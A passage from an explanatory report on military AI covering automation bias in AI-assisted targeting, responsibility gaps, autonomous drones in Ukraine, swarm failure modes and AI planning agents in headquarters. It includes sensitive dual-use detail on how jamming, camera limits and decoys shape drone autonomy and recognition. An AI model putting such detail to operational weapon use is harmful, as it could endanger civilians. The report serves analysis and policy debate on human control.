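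Willingness to approve a strike is also different from the ability to catch a mistake. An officer who becomes less willing to approve any of the machine's proposals will reject good ones along with bad ones. And an explanation can make a false target more convincing. The explanation for the school in Minab might have been that a military database listed the building as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, which would have been an accurate account of why the site was on the list.

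Not all military participants resist bad advice. In another experiment, cadets and officers playing drone operators followed wrong recommendations more often with AI help than without it. Time pressure did not strengthen the effect.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 81 Australian trainee officers watched film clips of a stranger appearing near a soldier on a reconnaissance mission and had to shoot or hold fire. Some clips carried correct or incorrect labels like those of a vision system, and others had none. The labels had no significant effect, even in a second round with darker, blurred footage. Wrong labels did not measurably mislead the trainees, but correct labels did not measurably help them either, even with clips they found difficult. When a stranger in military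 clothing produced an oddly shaped camera, the researchers' model puts the chance of a correct decision at only 32% in the clear footage, and replacing a wrong label with a correct one did not improve that estimate. The second round had just 27 participants, however, too few to rule out a modest effect.

People who could no longer see the evidence were much easier to sway. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 non-military participants a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time. A robot, which had warned them that it could be wrong, then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and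 accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than guessing.

The Australian trainees could watch the stranger's hands, while Holbrook's participants had only an uncertain memory. That may explain much of the difference, though the studies also differed in their participants and tasks. If it does, an analyst with a fresh photograph of a missile launcher is fairly well placed to resist a wrong label, and much better placed than an officer looking at a score for how likely a man is to be a militant.

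American officers favour human control in principle. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and found that they trusted AI more when it was precise, under some human control and subject to international oversight. But none of this work measured what share of false targets a real targeting staff catches late in a long shift, so it is unknown whether that share is closer to 80% or 20%.

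### What makes a check effective

A reviewer needs evidence that the software did not use. A recent photograph could have shown that the entry for the Minab school was outdated, but rereading the entry would not have. Some outputs are easier to test than others. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, points out that operators can compare a classifier's report of a tank with the sensor data, but can't know in advance whether an AI-written plan will work. Assessments of an enemy's intentions are also hard to check, because the information is incomplete.

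Extra time helps when the reviewer can use it to learn something new. Studying the same file for ten more minutes may add very little, but another drone pass in that time could confirm or rule out the target. The staff therefore has to be able to request that pass, and to forgo the strike if no answer comes.

Reviewers also need the authority to refuse a target. They should be able to send it back because the evidence is weak, without having to prove that the building is, for example, a school. If a headquarters counts approved targets per shift, its reviewers will learn to approve them. Their promotion also shouldn't depend on the officer who wants the strike.

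Pfaff wants systems to make uncertainty visible, and the cadets' response to information about testing suggests that people can use such information. A targeting screen could show the date of the oldest record behind each target, or mark cases unlike those in the model's training data. The warnings have to vary with the risk, because people will soon stop looking at a warning that is the same for every target.

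Finally, somebody has to record mistakes and report them to the people who can fix them. The analyst's note about the Minab school never reached those people. A headquarters could also add known false targets to the queue and count how many the reviewers reject, with a safeguard to prevent anyone from firing at them. Fifty false targets would be enough to distinguish a team that catches 80% from one that catches 20%. Such tests would also keep reviewers alert, which becomes harder as the software improves. Kahn and her colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

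### Who is responsible for a mistake?

Blaming someone for a wrongful death normally requires that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen and could have prevented it. Critics of military AI argue that when software helps choose a target, there can be no one who meets both conditions, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap. For example, the engineers who trained the classifier might never have seen the targeted building, the reviewer might have seen a score but not how the software produced it, and the commander might have approved a long list that others prepared. Each may have a fair excuse, and punishing the software would be pointless.

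In a related argument about decision-support systems, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini say that time pressure, limited human attention and opaque software can together leave the person who formally decides with only a marginal role in the decision.

Some writers fear that the gap would change how soldiers behave. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a worry that people who can blame a machine will take less care, and that their moral judgement will weaken through lack of practice. West Point's Modern War Institute thinks the change may be unconscious, because software presents statistical predictions so precisely that they look like definitive guidance.

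The usual reply is that commanders remain liable whatever tools they use. RUSI insists that commanders and analysts must answer for mistakes even when no person explicitly decided on the strike. This identifies whom to investigate, but an inquiry still has to establish what those people did wrong. A junior officer who relied on an approved system may have a good defence.

The reply is more convincing when it also covers earlier decisions. A commander who assigns a thousand targets to one reviewer has in effect allotted 29 seconds to each, and can foresee that the reviewer will approve some false targets. Kahn and colleagues similarly place the fault with senior levels if an army's procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. In most cases, then, somebody made a decision that deserves blame. Identifying that person depends on records of who set up the review and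 what they knew about its failures, and the armed force under investigation usually holds them.

### Might machines make fewer mistakes?

Supporters of military AI can point out that human judgement is flawed too. People get tired and frightened, as the crew of the Vincennes was, while a classifier performs the same at the end of a shift as at the beginning. Adding a person can even make a good system worse. Lushenko cites research in which teams of people and machines did worse than the better of the two alone.

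The invented territory shows how strong this argument could be. If engineers cut the classifier's false flags from 1% of civilians to 0.1%, it would wrongly flag 990 people. Careless reviewers who caught 20% of those errors would leave 792 civilians on the list, compared with 1,980 when careful reviewers checked the old classifier's flags. Real systems may be far less accurate than this improved classifier. In the Pentagon's older figures, Maven identified objects less accurately than human analysts did.

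A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer errors. Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale with a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. Suppose the people are wrong about 10% of their targets and the AI system about 2%. The system would make ten mistakes in ten days, as many as the people make in a year. Shereshevsky's own concern extends to lawful targets. Armed forces have never had to attack everything the law allows, and they often lacked the capacity. Software weakens that practical limit even when every target it lists is correct.

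A fair test would give the same cases to analysts alone, to the software alone and to analysts using the software. It would count missed targets separately from false ones, and include night shifts, bad weather and deliberate deception by an enemy. Researchers would need an independent way to know the right answers, which is feasible on a training range but very difficult in a war, where the force that carried out a strike often controls the evidence afterwards. It is just as important to include the proposed targets that reviewers rejected, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the reviewers were catching the machine's mistakes or adding their own.

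## How far can weapons find and attack targets on their own?

A reviewer can reject a target only if they see it before the attack, and some weapons have attacked without that review for decades. The US Navy put the Phalanx gun into service in 1980, and in automatic mode it finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles without waiting for approval. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the last 1,500 metres to a ship in five seconds, which is too little time for anyone to study it. Armed forces have since given weapons much harder recognition tasks than spotting a missile over open sea.

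### A ladder of autonomy

| Rung | Example | What people choose | What the machine chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic defence | Phalanx naval gun | When to switch it on | Which incoming object to shoot |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | Israel's Harpy | The area and the types of radar | Which radar to attack |
| Homing on a picked target | Ukraine's Lupynis-10-TFL-1 | The target | The path over the last 500 metres |
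| Searching an area | The American-made Hornet | The area and the types of target | Which object to attack, though the human role is disputed |
| Cooperating group | Small Russian drones in groups of two to six | The area and the types of target | Which object to attack, and which drone attacks it |

The rungs are ordered by how much the software has to work out about its surroundings, which doesn't always match how little people decide. The Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on a radar whose signal matches one in its memory. Nobody picks the particular radar, so the Harpy is an autonomous weapon in the strict sense, while the much newer Lupynis is not. But the Harpy's software has less to work out than that of a drone with a camera, which has to interpret an image, because few civilian objects give off a signal like an air-defence radar's.

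NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) gives a journalist's eyewitness account of a test of the Lupynis drone outside Kyiv. The pilot steered towards an old car on a dirt road, selected it, saw a red flash that meant the drone had locked on, and let go of the control stick. The drone flew the rest of the way by itself. Such software can work by finding the patch of each new video frame that best matches the one the pilot marked, then steering to keep that patch in the centre. It doesn't have to identify the object as a car. The lock can also drift off the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

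A drone that searches an area has to recognise its target on its own. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes said that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them.

Weapons that attack as a group must also divide up the work. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) found that drones in Ukraine then operated "in stacks rather than swarms", meaning that several human operators coordinated them over ordinary communications. By 2025 some Ukrainian crews were using groups of three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. The operator set the zone and ordered the strikes, and the software worked out when each bomber should act based on its distance, battery and remaining bombs.

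### Why jamming favours on-board software

A drone's receiver has to separate the pilot's commands from other radio signals. In open air, a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so if the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 500 metres from it, the jammer's signal arrives 400 times stronger. Pilots can increase their transmitting power or change frequency, but the problem gets worse as the drone dives towards a defended target and hills or trees block the pilot's signal. Software therefore often takes over from the pilot for the last few hundred metres.

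VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a case near the village of Borysivka. Ukrainian crews sent two ordinary drones against a suspected Russian drone team in some warehouses, but jamming brought both down. A third crew sent a Bumblebee, a quadcopter that can lock on to a target. The crew checked the building against a map and handed control to the drone. It lost its link near the ground but still hit the wall. Nobody knows whether it hurt any soldiers.

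Terminal guidance doesn't help if a drone loses its link soon after launch. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in 2024 that Russia was jamming along the front line instead of near the targets, so drones lost contact before they got close enough to lock on. A drone then has to navigate alone, often without satellite positioning, by comparing the ground with stored images. Fibre-optic cable is a simpler solution because radio jamming doesn't affect it, though the drone has to trail the cable behind it. Both armies turned to cable while their image-recognition software was still poor.

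Cutting the link between a drone and its operator also leaves the enemy no signal to trace back to the operator. It lets one person oversee several drones, which matters to an army short of soldiers.

### What holds the software back

An autonomous drone has to carry the computer that runs its AI models. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports, citing developers, that most of them fit their models onto a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. A more powerful board weighs more, drains the battery faster and leaves less room for explosives, and it is destroyed when the drone hits its target.

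Cameras also limit how far away a drone can recognise a target. Suppose a cheap camera takes pictures 640 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view. At 500 metres the picture spans a kilometre, so a six-metre truck is about four pixels long. A lens with a 30-degree view would give the truck 14 pixels, but the picture would span only 270 metres and the drone might never find the truck. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer said that the cameras on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small drones that a pilot flies through a video feed, couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry tested drones at that distance, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Each had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. This suggests progress, though we can't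 tell from the ministry's requirement how many drones met it.

Recognition also gets worse when targets or their surroundings stop resembling the training footage. Snow can cause this, and so can disguise. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russia's bomber bases in 2025, the Russians repainted their aircraft and laid loose tyres on them, and defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks. Decoys instead imitate the features the software is trained to recognise. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed tanks that human pilots could see. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company, told the same outlet that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. That figure appears to be the model's own confidence score, which can be high even when the model is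 wrong.

Telling fighters from civilians is harder still, because the difference often isn't visible. A van carrying ammunition can look the same as one carrying bread. A soldier can also stop being a legitimate target in a second, for example by surrendering. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* opens with a captured Russian who saw only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered. A pilot watching through the camera can notice raised hands and call off the attack. A drone with no link to a pilot would need software that recognises surrender, including by a wounded man who can't lift his arms.

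Testing could in principle show how often such mistakes happen. If a drone makes no wrong attacks in 3,000 independent trials, its testers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, but only for the conditions they tested. Ten types of target, four seasons, three levels of light and five kinds of weather or smoke make 600 combinations, and 3,000 trials of each would take 1.8 million flights. Simulators can run many of these trials, but only for situations their designers thought of, and the enemy is looking for situations they missed. Each software update also makes earlier results less relevant.

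Autonomous attack is easier to start with in the air, where few civilian objects resemble a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. According to a New York Times report that the blogger JL (2026) reposted in June, Ukrainian interceptors have made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November.

### How many drones, and how often do they hit?

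Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, estimated in early 2025 that 0.5% of the drones Ukraine bought had AI guidance and that the military wanted at least half to have it in 2025. Breaking Defense (2025) reported her estimate, along with a claim that such drones were three or four times as likely to hit. If that is right, upgrading half of a fleet of constant size would multiply hits by 2 to 2.5, far less than the twelvefold rise in killing power that the article predicted.

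It is unclear whether Ukraine reached its goal. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance spread to short-range FPV drones during 2025 and to fixed-wing drones with a range of around 150 miles in 2026. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). At that rate Ukraine would use about 40,000 a year, while its factories make millions of FPV drones, so even if every Hornet were highly autonomous, they could still make up only a percent or two of the fleet. According to VTC News, drones that people flew all the way to the target still caused most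 of the casualties.

Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since January. It gave no starting number, so the increase could be from 100 to 1,000 or from 10,000 to 100,000.

Most claims about hit rates come from interested parties, either companies selling the weapons or countries at war. The Fourth Law, which makes the Lupynis, says its guidance module raises hit rates two to five times. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that manually flown drones hit 30–50% of the time, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. A fivefold rise from that baseline would exceed 100%, so it is possible only where jamming has already cut pilots' hit rate to 20% or less. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, also told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective", which is far more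 than his company's own figures support.

Hit rates also depend on which drones are counted. If a unit launches 100 drones, loses 40 before they lock on and hits with 45 of the rest, it can report a rate of 45% or 75%. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that Russia claimed a rate of 77.7% for the Lancet by mid-2024. Outsiders can hardly check this from published videos because, as CNAS points out, almost all of them show successful strikes. An improvement in hit rates is still believable, because a drone that keeps steering after it loses its link should hit more often than one that doesn't, and both armies have kept buying drones that can do this.

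### Has software chosen the target in a real attack?

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. About half a dozen small fixed-wing drones flew into the city without transmitting any radio signals, and one hit the wall of an apartment building near a petrol station, killing three civilians. Ukrainian investigators found no antennas for reaching an operator. They did find an Nvidia minicomputer, and because it was unencrypted they could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code listing what to attack. The New York Times published these findings in August, and Nvidia confirmed to the paper that the photographed modules were its Jetson Orin. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian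 AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

There is strong evidence that no pilot chose the aim point, since no pilot could reach the drone. But the operators had sent it towards that particular petrol station and had chosen the type of object to attack, most likely a propane tank, leaving the software to pick which one to hit. The three people died because the drone failed to clear a building on its way in, which is a navigation failure, and not because the software mistook them for something else.

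Earlier claims are less well supported. A Ukrainian specialist in electronic warfare reported in May 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 small drones a day that selected targets and could strike without human authorisation. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, in which drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The claim comes from a drone-maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, gives it some support. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed soldiers in autonomous mode as early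 as 2024.

The Hornets matter more because there are so many of them. Ukraine's defence ministry maintains that a human decides to use AI guidance, while Brown's description sounds like a weapon that finds its own targets. Both could be true if the ministry counts sending a Hornet to a stretch of road as the decision. *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (Modern Ghana, 2026) reports that the maker, Perennial Autonomy, declined to explain the piloting system. *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that the Bumblebee's software identifies targets and the operator chooses among them. Both armies have probably attacked objects that only software selected, but it is still unproven that either does so routinely.

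### Crewless jets and Chinese swarms

America's uncrewed combat aircraft have not yet done anything comparable. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is building uncrewed jets to fly alongside piloted fighters. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two competing designs into production, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, and it wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. It buys the autonomy software separately from the airframe, and the YFQ-44A has switched between two companies' software mid-flight.

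By late September the Air Force had received its first two aircraft, which it called semi-autonomous, at a base in Nevada for experiments. In October the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave a YFQ-44A high-level tactical directions, which its software carried out, according to Hindustan Times. These flights show that the software can fly a jet and follow a crewed leader, but not how well it would work against an enemy who jams the link between the two aircraft or does something nobody rehearsed.

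China's demonstrations are harder to judge. In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed one soldier controlling more than 200 fixed-wing drones. A military researcher said the drones could plan their own routes under jamming, but nobody outside China has verified this. The number of drones is weak evidence of autonomy, because companies that stage light shows fly thousands from one computer by giving each a route in advance. A more convincing test would remove 50 drones in mid-flight, jam half of the others and move the targets, to see whether the remaining drones divided up the work again. Ruzic also describes a swarm of L30 uncrewed boats that practised patrol and interception off Zhuhai in March 2026, and takes it as a sign that Chinese technology matches Western research, but an exercise in home waters is weak evidence for that.

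### Why groups fail differently

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi missile flew towards a group of allied ships. The battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips, to decoy it. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri. The chaff and the gun had both worked as designed, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

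Larger groups have more ways for such accidents to happen. Ten drones form 45 pairs and 200 form 19,900, and interactions can also involve three or more drones at once. Jamming can split a group in two, and both halves may then send a drone to the same truck while neither attacks the next one.

Drones that share information can become overconfident by counting the same sighting more than once. Suppose one drone's software starts at even odds and, after a sighting, estimates a 60% probability that a shape is a missile launcher. The drone sends this report to the others, which relay it. If software receives the report by five routes and treats it as five independent sightings, its estimate rises to 88%, although no drone has observed the shape again. Engineers can prevent this by labelling each report with its origin, provided the labels aren't lost over a poor radio link.

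Drones running copies of one program also share its faults. A hundred tired pilots will make different mistakes, but if snow causes a model to confuse ambulances with army trucks, every drone using it in those conditions will make the same mistake.

Machines on opposing sides may also interact. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon booksellers pushed a textbook about flies above $23 million. One program set its price just below its rival's, while the rival set its price at about 1.27 times the first. Each rule was harmless alone, but together they raised both prices by roughly 27% with each round of updates. Two forces whose drones respond to each other's movements could enter a similar spiral within seconds, and neither could test for it beforehand because the enemy's software is secret.

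### What a commander still controls

A commander can limit the area a weapon searches, which may reduce mistakes more than better software would. A drone watching a town with 5,000 civilian vehicles has a thousand times as many chances to mistake one for a target as a drone watching a supply road that five use. The limit works only while the drone can track its own position. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert warned that a system error during a 200-kilometre flight could turn a drone into a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

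How long a weapon searches matters because the commander's knowledge goes out of date. A road that was empty of civilians at noon may be full of them by one o'clock. A timer can end the search before then, but this means losing some drones that would have found a target later.

How much harm a mistake can do depends on the type of target a drone is trained to attack. A drone that attacks only tanks and rocket launchers will leave many supply vans alone, but it will seldom kill civilians. Whoever trained the Zaporizhzhia drone to look for propane tanks had accepted an explosion beside a city street before anyone launched it.

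The ability to recall a drone is the hardest form of human control to keep, because it needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Designers can make a drone turn away unless it receives an order to continue, but then the enemy can easily stop the attack by jamming the link. If they instead make it attack unless it receives an order to stop, nobody can call it off once the link is jammed, even if the commander has just seen a school bus turn onto the road.

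## How could AI change headquarters and the way commanders decide?

A headquarters exists to prepare its commander's decisions, such as what a drone should do if its radio link fails after launch. A large headquarters employs hundreds of people for this work, and AI agents could take over much of it. Whether commanders would then decide better depends on which parts of the work are slow and how much officers learn by doing it themselves.

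### Why headquarters grew

*Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025) traces the modern staff to reforms of the French revolutionary period, which Napoleon used and the Prussians later refined. NATO and American headquarters still divide the work among numbered sections. Section 2 handles intelligence, section 3 runs current operations, section 4 supplies the force and section 5 plans ahead. Others cover personnel, communications, training, budgets and relations with civilians.

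Headquarters added specialists with each new kind of warfare. Jensen argues in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) that headquarters grew to cope with the information and decisions that came with air, space and information warfare, and that the additions now bring diminishing returns. Simple arithmetic supports him, because the work of coordination can grow much faster than the staff. Nine sections form 36 pairs that may need to agree on something, and if each section splits in two, the number of pairs rises to 153.

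### One plan, with and without agents

Suppose the enemy division on the coast road will reach a river in 48 hours, and the commander wants to hold it there for three days. The intelligence section works out that the division could cross at two bridges and a ford. Planners draft three courses of action. Logistics officers find that one plan needs more artillery shells than their trucks can deliver, so the planners rewrite it. The staff then tests each plan in a war game against officers acting as the enemy, the commander chooses one, and the staff writes the orders.

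Suppose this takes 16 hours. The staff spend ten hours drafting, calculating and waiting for other sections, four waiting for a patrol to find out whether tanks can cross the ford, and two in discussion with the commander. The brigades then have 32 hours to make their own plans and move.

In the agent-based design that Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer, a few officers give a planning agent the aim and the limits, and it drafts a plan using doctrine and past campaigns. Other agents check the draft against supplies, the readiness of units and the enemy's likely routes, and report any problems. They might find a shortage of shells within minutes, before anyone has read the draft.

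If the agents cut the ten hours to one, the cycle falls from 16 hours to seven, because the patrol and the discussion take as long as before. The cycle is then about 2.3 times faster, which is far less than the cut from days to minutes that CSIS claims, but still useful because the brigades get 41 hours instead of 32. The commander could save two more hours by skipping the discussion, but the discussion is when people find out whether they have understood the aim.

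### Three designs for a smaller staff

Jensen and Strohmeyer propose three ways to organise such a headquarters.

| Design | What the agents do | What people do | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | One agent works for each staff section and exchanges data with the others | Small teams of specialists check their own agent | The links between agents |
| Relational | Several complete teams of agents produce competing plans | The commander, or a few officers, choose among the plans | The skill and survival of those few people |
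| Adaptive | A planning agent drafts, and operations agents keep testing and correcting the draft | A small staff steers the process and interprets the results | Constant revision, which can delay a decision or split the effort |

Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend the Adaptive design, but their evidence is thin. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to score each design against three Chinese campaigns (a blockade, a wave of precision strikes and a landing), and discussed the output in three workshops of about ten officers each. No real staff tried any of the designs. They write that the Adaptive design came first in every scenario, but in their appendix the Relational design scores higher against the landing, 4.60 to 4.23. They also give the Adaptive design an average of 4.39, while its scores in the three scenarios average 4.23.

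The differences between the designs are statistically significant, with 90 scores for each. But repeated answers from three language models can only show that the models consistently score some designs higher than others. The finding that smaller staffs produced more workable options faster likewise reflects the models' assumptions. CSIS discloses that the Pentagon's digital and AI office paid for the study, and Strohmeyer works at Scale AI, whose Donovan platform the researchers used. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results illustrative and ask for several years of experiments with competing designs.

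### The Air Force's planning sprints

The US Air Force has tested a narrower use of AI with real crews. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software developers watch battle managers at work, spend about two weeks building tools for them, and then compare how crews perform with and without the tools.

Six company teams and one military team took part in DASH 2, a July 2025 trial in which the task was to choose the best available weapon for a target. Major General Robert Claude, of the group that runs the trials, said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software produced 400 times as many plans per minute.

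Other official figures don't match his. In *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026), Colonel John Ohlund, the group's director, said the machines were 16 times faster, but eight seconds against 16 minutes is 120 times faster. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) reports 30 times as many options, but ten against three is only about three times as many. The officials may have been describing different tools, or Ohlund may have included the time that crews took to check the output. The software was clearly much faster, but none of these multiples is very reliable.

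The accounts also differ on quality. The Department of War says the software is as accurate as people, while Claude said that not all of its plans would work. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example, a plan that relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Both statements could be true if the crews made mistakes just as often. Even then, the number of plans makes the mistakes harder to find. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. One algorithm's recommendations were valid 70% of the time. At that rate, 90 of the 300 would be wrong, some in ways only a specialist would notice. If a commander needs only three good plans, the other 297 add little unless the software ranks them well.

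In September 2025, DASH 3 gave the tools the harder task of planning a whole sequence of actions. A bomber, for example, might have several routes to its target, each needing different refuelling, jamming and attacks on air defences. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took around 19 minutes and 48% of their options were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options were viable.

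This compares the best tool with typical people. Henley, who writes for the Air Force wing that hosted the trial, doesn't give results for the other tools, the number of problems or the judges' definition of "viable". The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so the organisers added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. DASH 3 was therefore a weak test of whether the developers had fixed errors like the infrared one. Still, if the judges were fair, more than half of the trained crews' options would not have worked, and even a tool that scored well below 97% would have helped them.

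None of these accounts names the AI models behind the tools. The Air Force has since tried newer tools, starting with a larger experiment in May 2026. Ohlund said that early trends resembled the previous results but that analysis was continuing (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). Henley (2026) reported another DASH in September, in which a Space Force member led a mixed crew. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes government-owned software from that event that lets competing companies' tools run together.

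### What the Army War College found

The US Army War College tested language models on broader staff work with staff officers of US Army North, a theatre army headquarters. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that the models could not calculate reliably or reason properly about geography, and that they lost track of information outside their context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. A staff planning the defence of the river would need these abilities to time a convoy, judge whether guns can reach the ford and remember a limit the commander set two days earlier.

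Wilcox and Metcalf don't name the model in that trial. In a later game about the Pacific, on 18 July 2025, the team used Donovan running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Its first plan looked sound but didn't account for limits on resources. The players noticed after 30 minutes, yet one still defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of this anchoring, or sticking too closely to a first suggestion.

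OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trials with a newer model, though the college is expanding its use of AI in wargames. The first two weaknesses are probably the easiest to fix, because an agent can use a calculator for sums and mapping software for distances. The DASH 3 tools accounted for fuel, timing and routes in under a minute. However, better models could make anchoring worse, because their first plan would look more convincing.

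Another exercise bears on whether AI can come up with new ideas. On 1 July 2025, student strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. They left Taiwan out, and Donovan never prompted them to consider it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason abductively, that is, find an explanation or idea that fits an unprecedented situation, but they call their evidence anecdotal. The students missed Taiwan too, and one exercise with one system can't show that every model lacks this ability.

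Pfaff, who also writes for the War College, takes nearly the opposite view: he thinks AI is especially valuable for supporting abductive reasoning. In his example, a model flags enemy armour in an odd formation, too spread out for defence and too irregular for attack. Soldiers suggest it may be a feint or protecting something valuable, such as air defences. The model then searches for radio signals and supply movements that would fit either explanation. Because people supply the explanations in this example and the model helps to test them, the two views are closer than they first appear.

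### What remains for people to decide

Pfaff argues more broadly that AI redistributes thinking between people and machines as well as speeding it up. Officers used to assemble the picture of the battle. Software now does more of that, and the officers interpret the picture, weigh the risks and choose. Testing the software alone therefore isn't enough, since a good model can serve a staff badly if its screens hide which of its outputs are uncertain. Pfaff wants to measure whether the whole system of people and software makes the battlefield easier to understand, helps people form plausible explanations and improves with feedback.

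Feedback on plans is hard to interpret. Pfaff points out that a plan can fail and still have been the best one available, or succeed for bad reasons. Suppose one planner's choices succeed 70% of the time and another's 50%. Each would have to plan more than 90 comparable battles before we could tell from the results, with reasonable confidence, who was better, and no general fights that many. Simulations can provide enough battles, and Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that a senior Air Force official expects AI to transform wargames. But the planner who does better in a simulation may not be the one who would do better in real battles.

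In *Prediction and Judgment*, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay (2022) argue that people would matter more as AI improves. They treat AI as a technology for prediction, by which they mean filling in missing information. A decision also needs judgment, which they define as settling what matters and how much. When one of two things that people use together becomes easier to get, the other usually becomes more valuable, so they expect human judgment to become more valuable as AI makes prediction easier.

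In the river example, suppose software predicts that blowing up both bridges gives an 80% chance of holding the division for three days, and that defending them intact gives 60%. The town will need the bridges after the war. If holding the division is worth 100 points, the first plan scores 80, and the second scores 60 plus whatever the bridges are worth. The commander should keep the bridges if they are worth more than 20 points. That value can't come from a forecast of the battle, so somebody has to set it, and will have to set such values more often as the software presents more choices of this kind.

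The argument is weaker if AI can also judge. A model could study a commander's past decisions and predict how much he or she would value a bridge. For routine choices with hundreds of precedents, it might do this as consistently as the commander. That kind of judgment would then become plentiful too. Goldfarb and Lindsay made their argument before the release of ChatGPT, about systems with much narrower abilities.

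Unprecedented decisions are a harder case, because there is no record to learn from. Jensen and Strohmeyer point to the Soviet submarine commanders who held back during the Cuban missile crisis, and concede that human discretion could be vital early in a blockade. A capable enough AI might hold back too, but it would be applying values that someone chose when training or instructing it. People would still have made the judgment, but before the battle, and perhaps at a software company. A government might reasonably want its commander to set the value of the bridges even if a model could estimate it well.

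Andrew Hill and Dustin Blair, whom Wilcox and Metcalf cite, go further and speculate that commanders may carry out valid strategies that no human can understand. A commander could still refuse, but the only good grounds for refusing would be the system's track record, which would be short in war.

### One headquarters or many?

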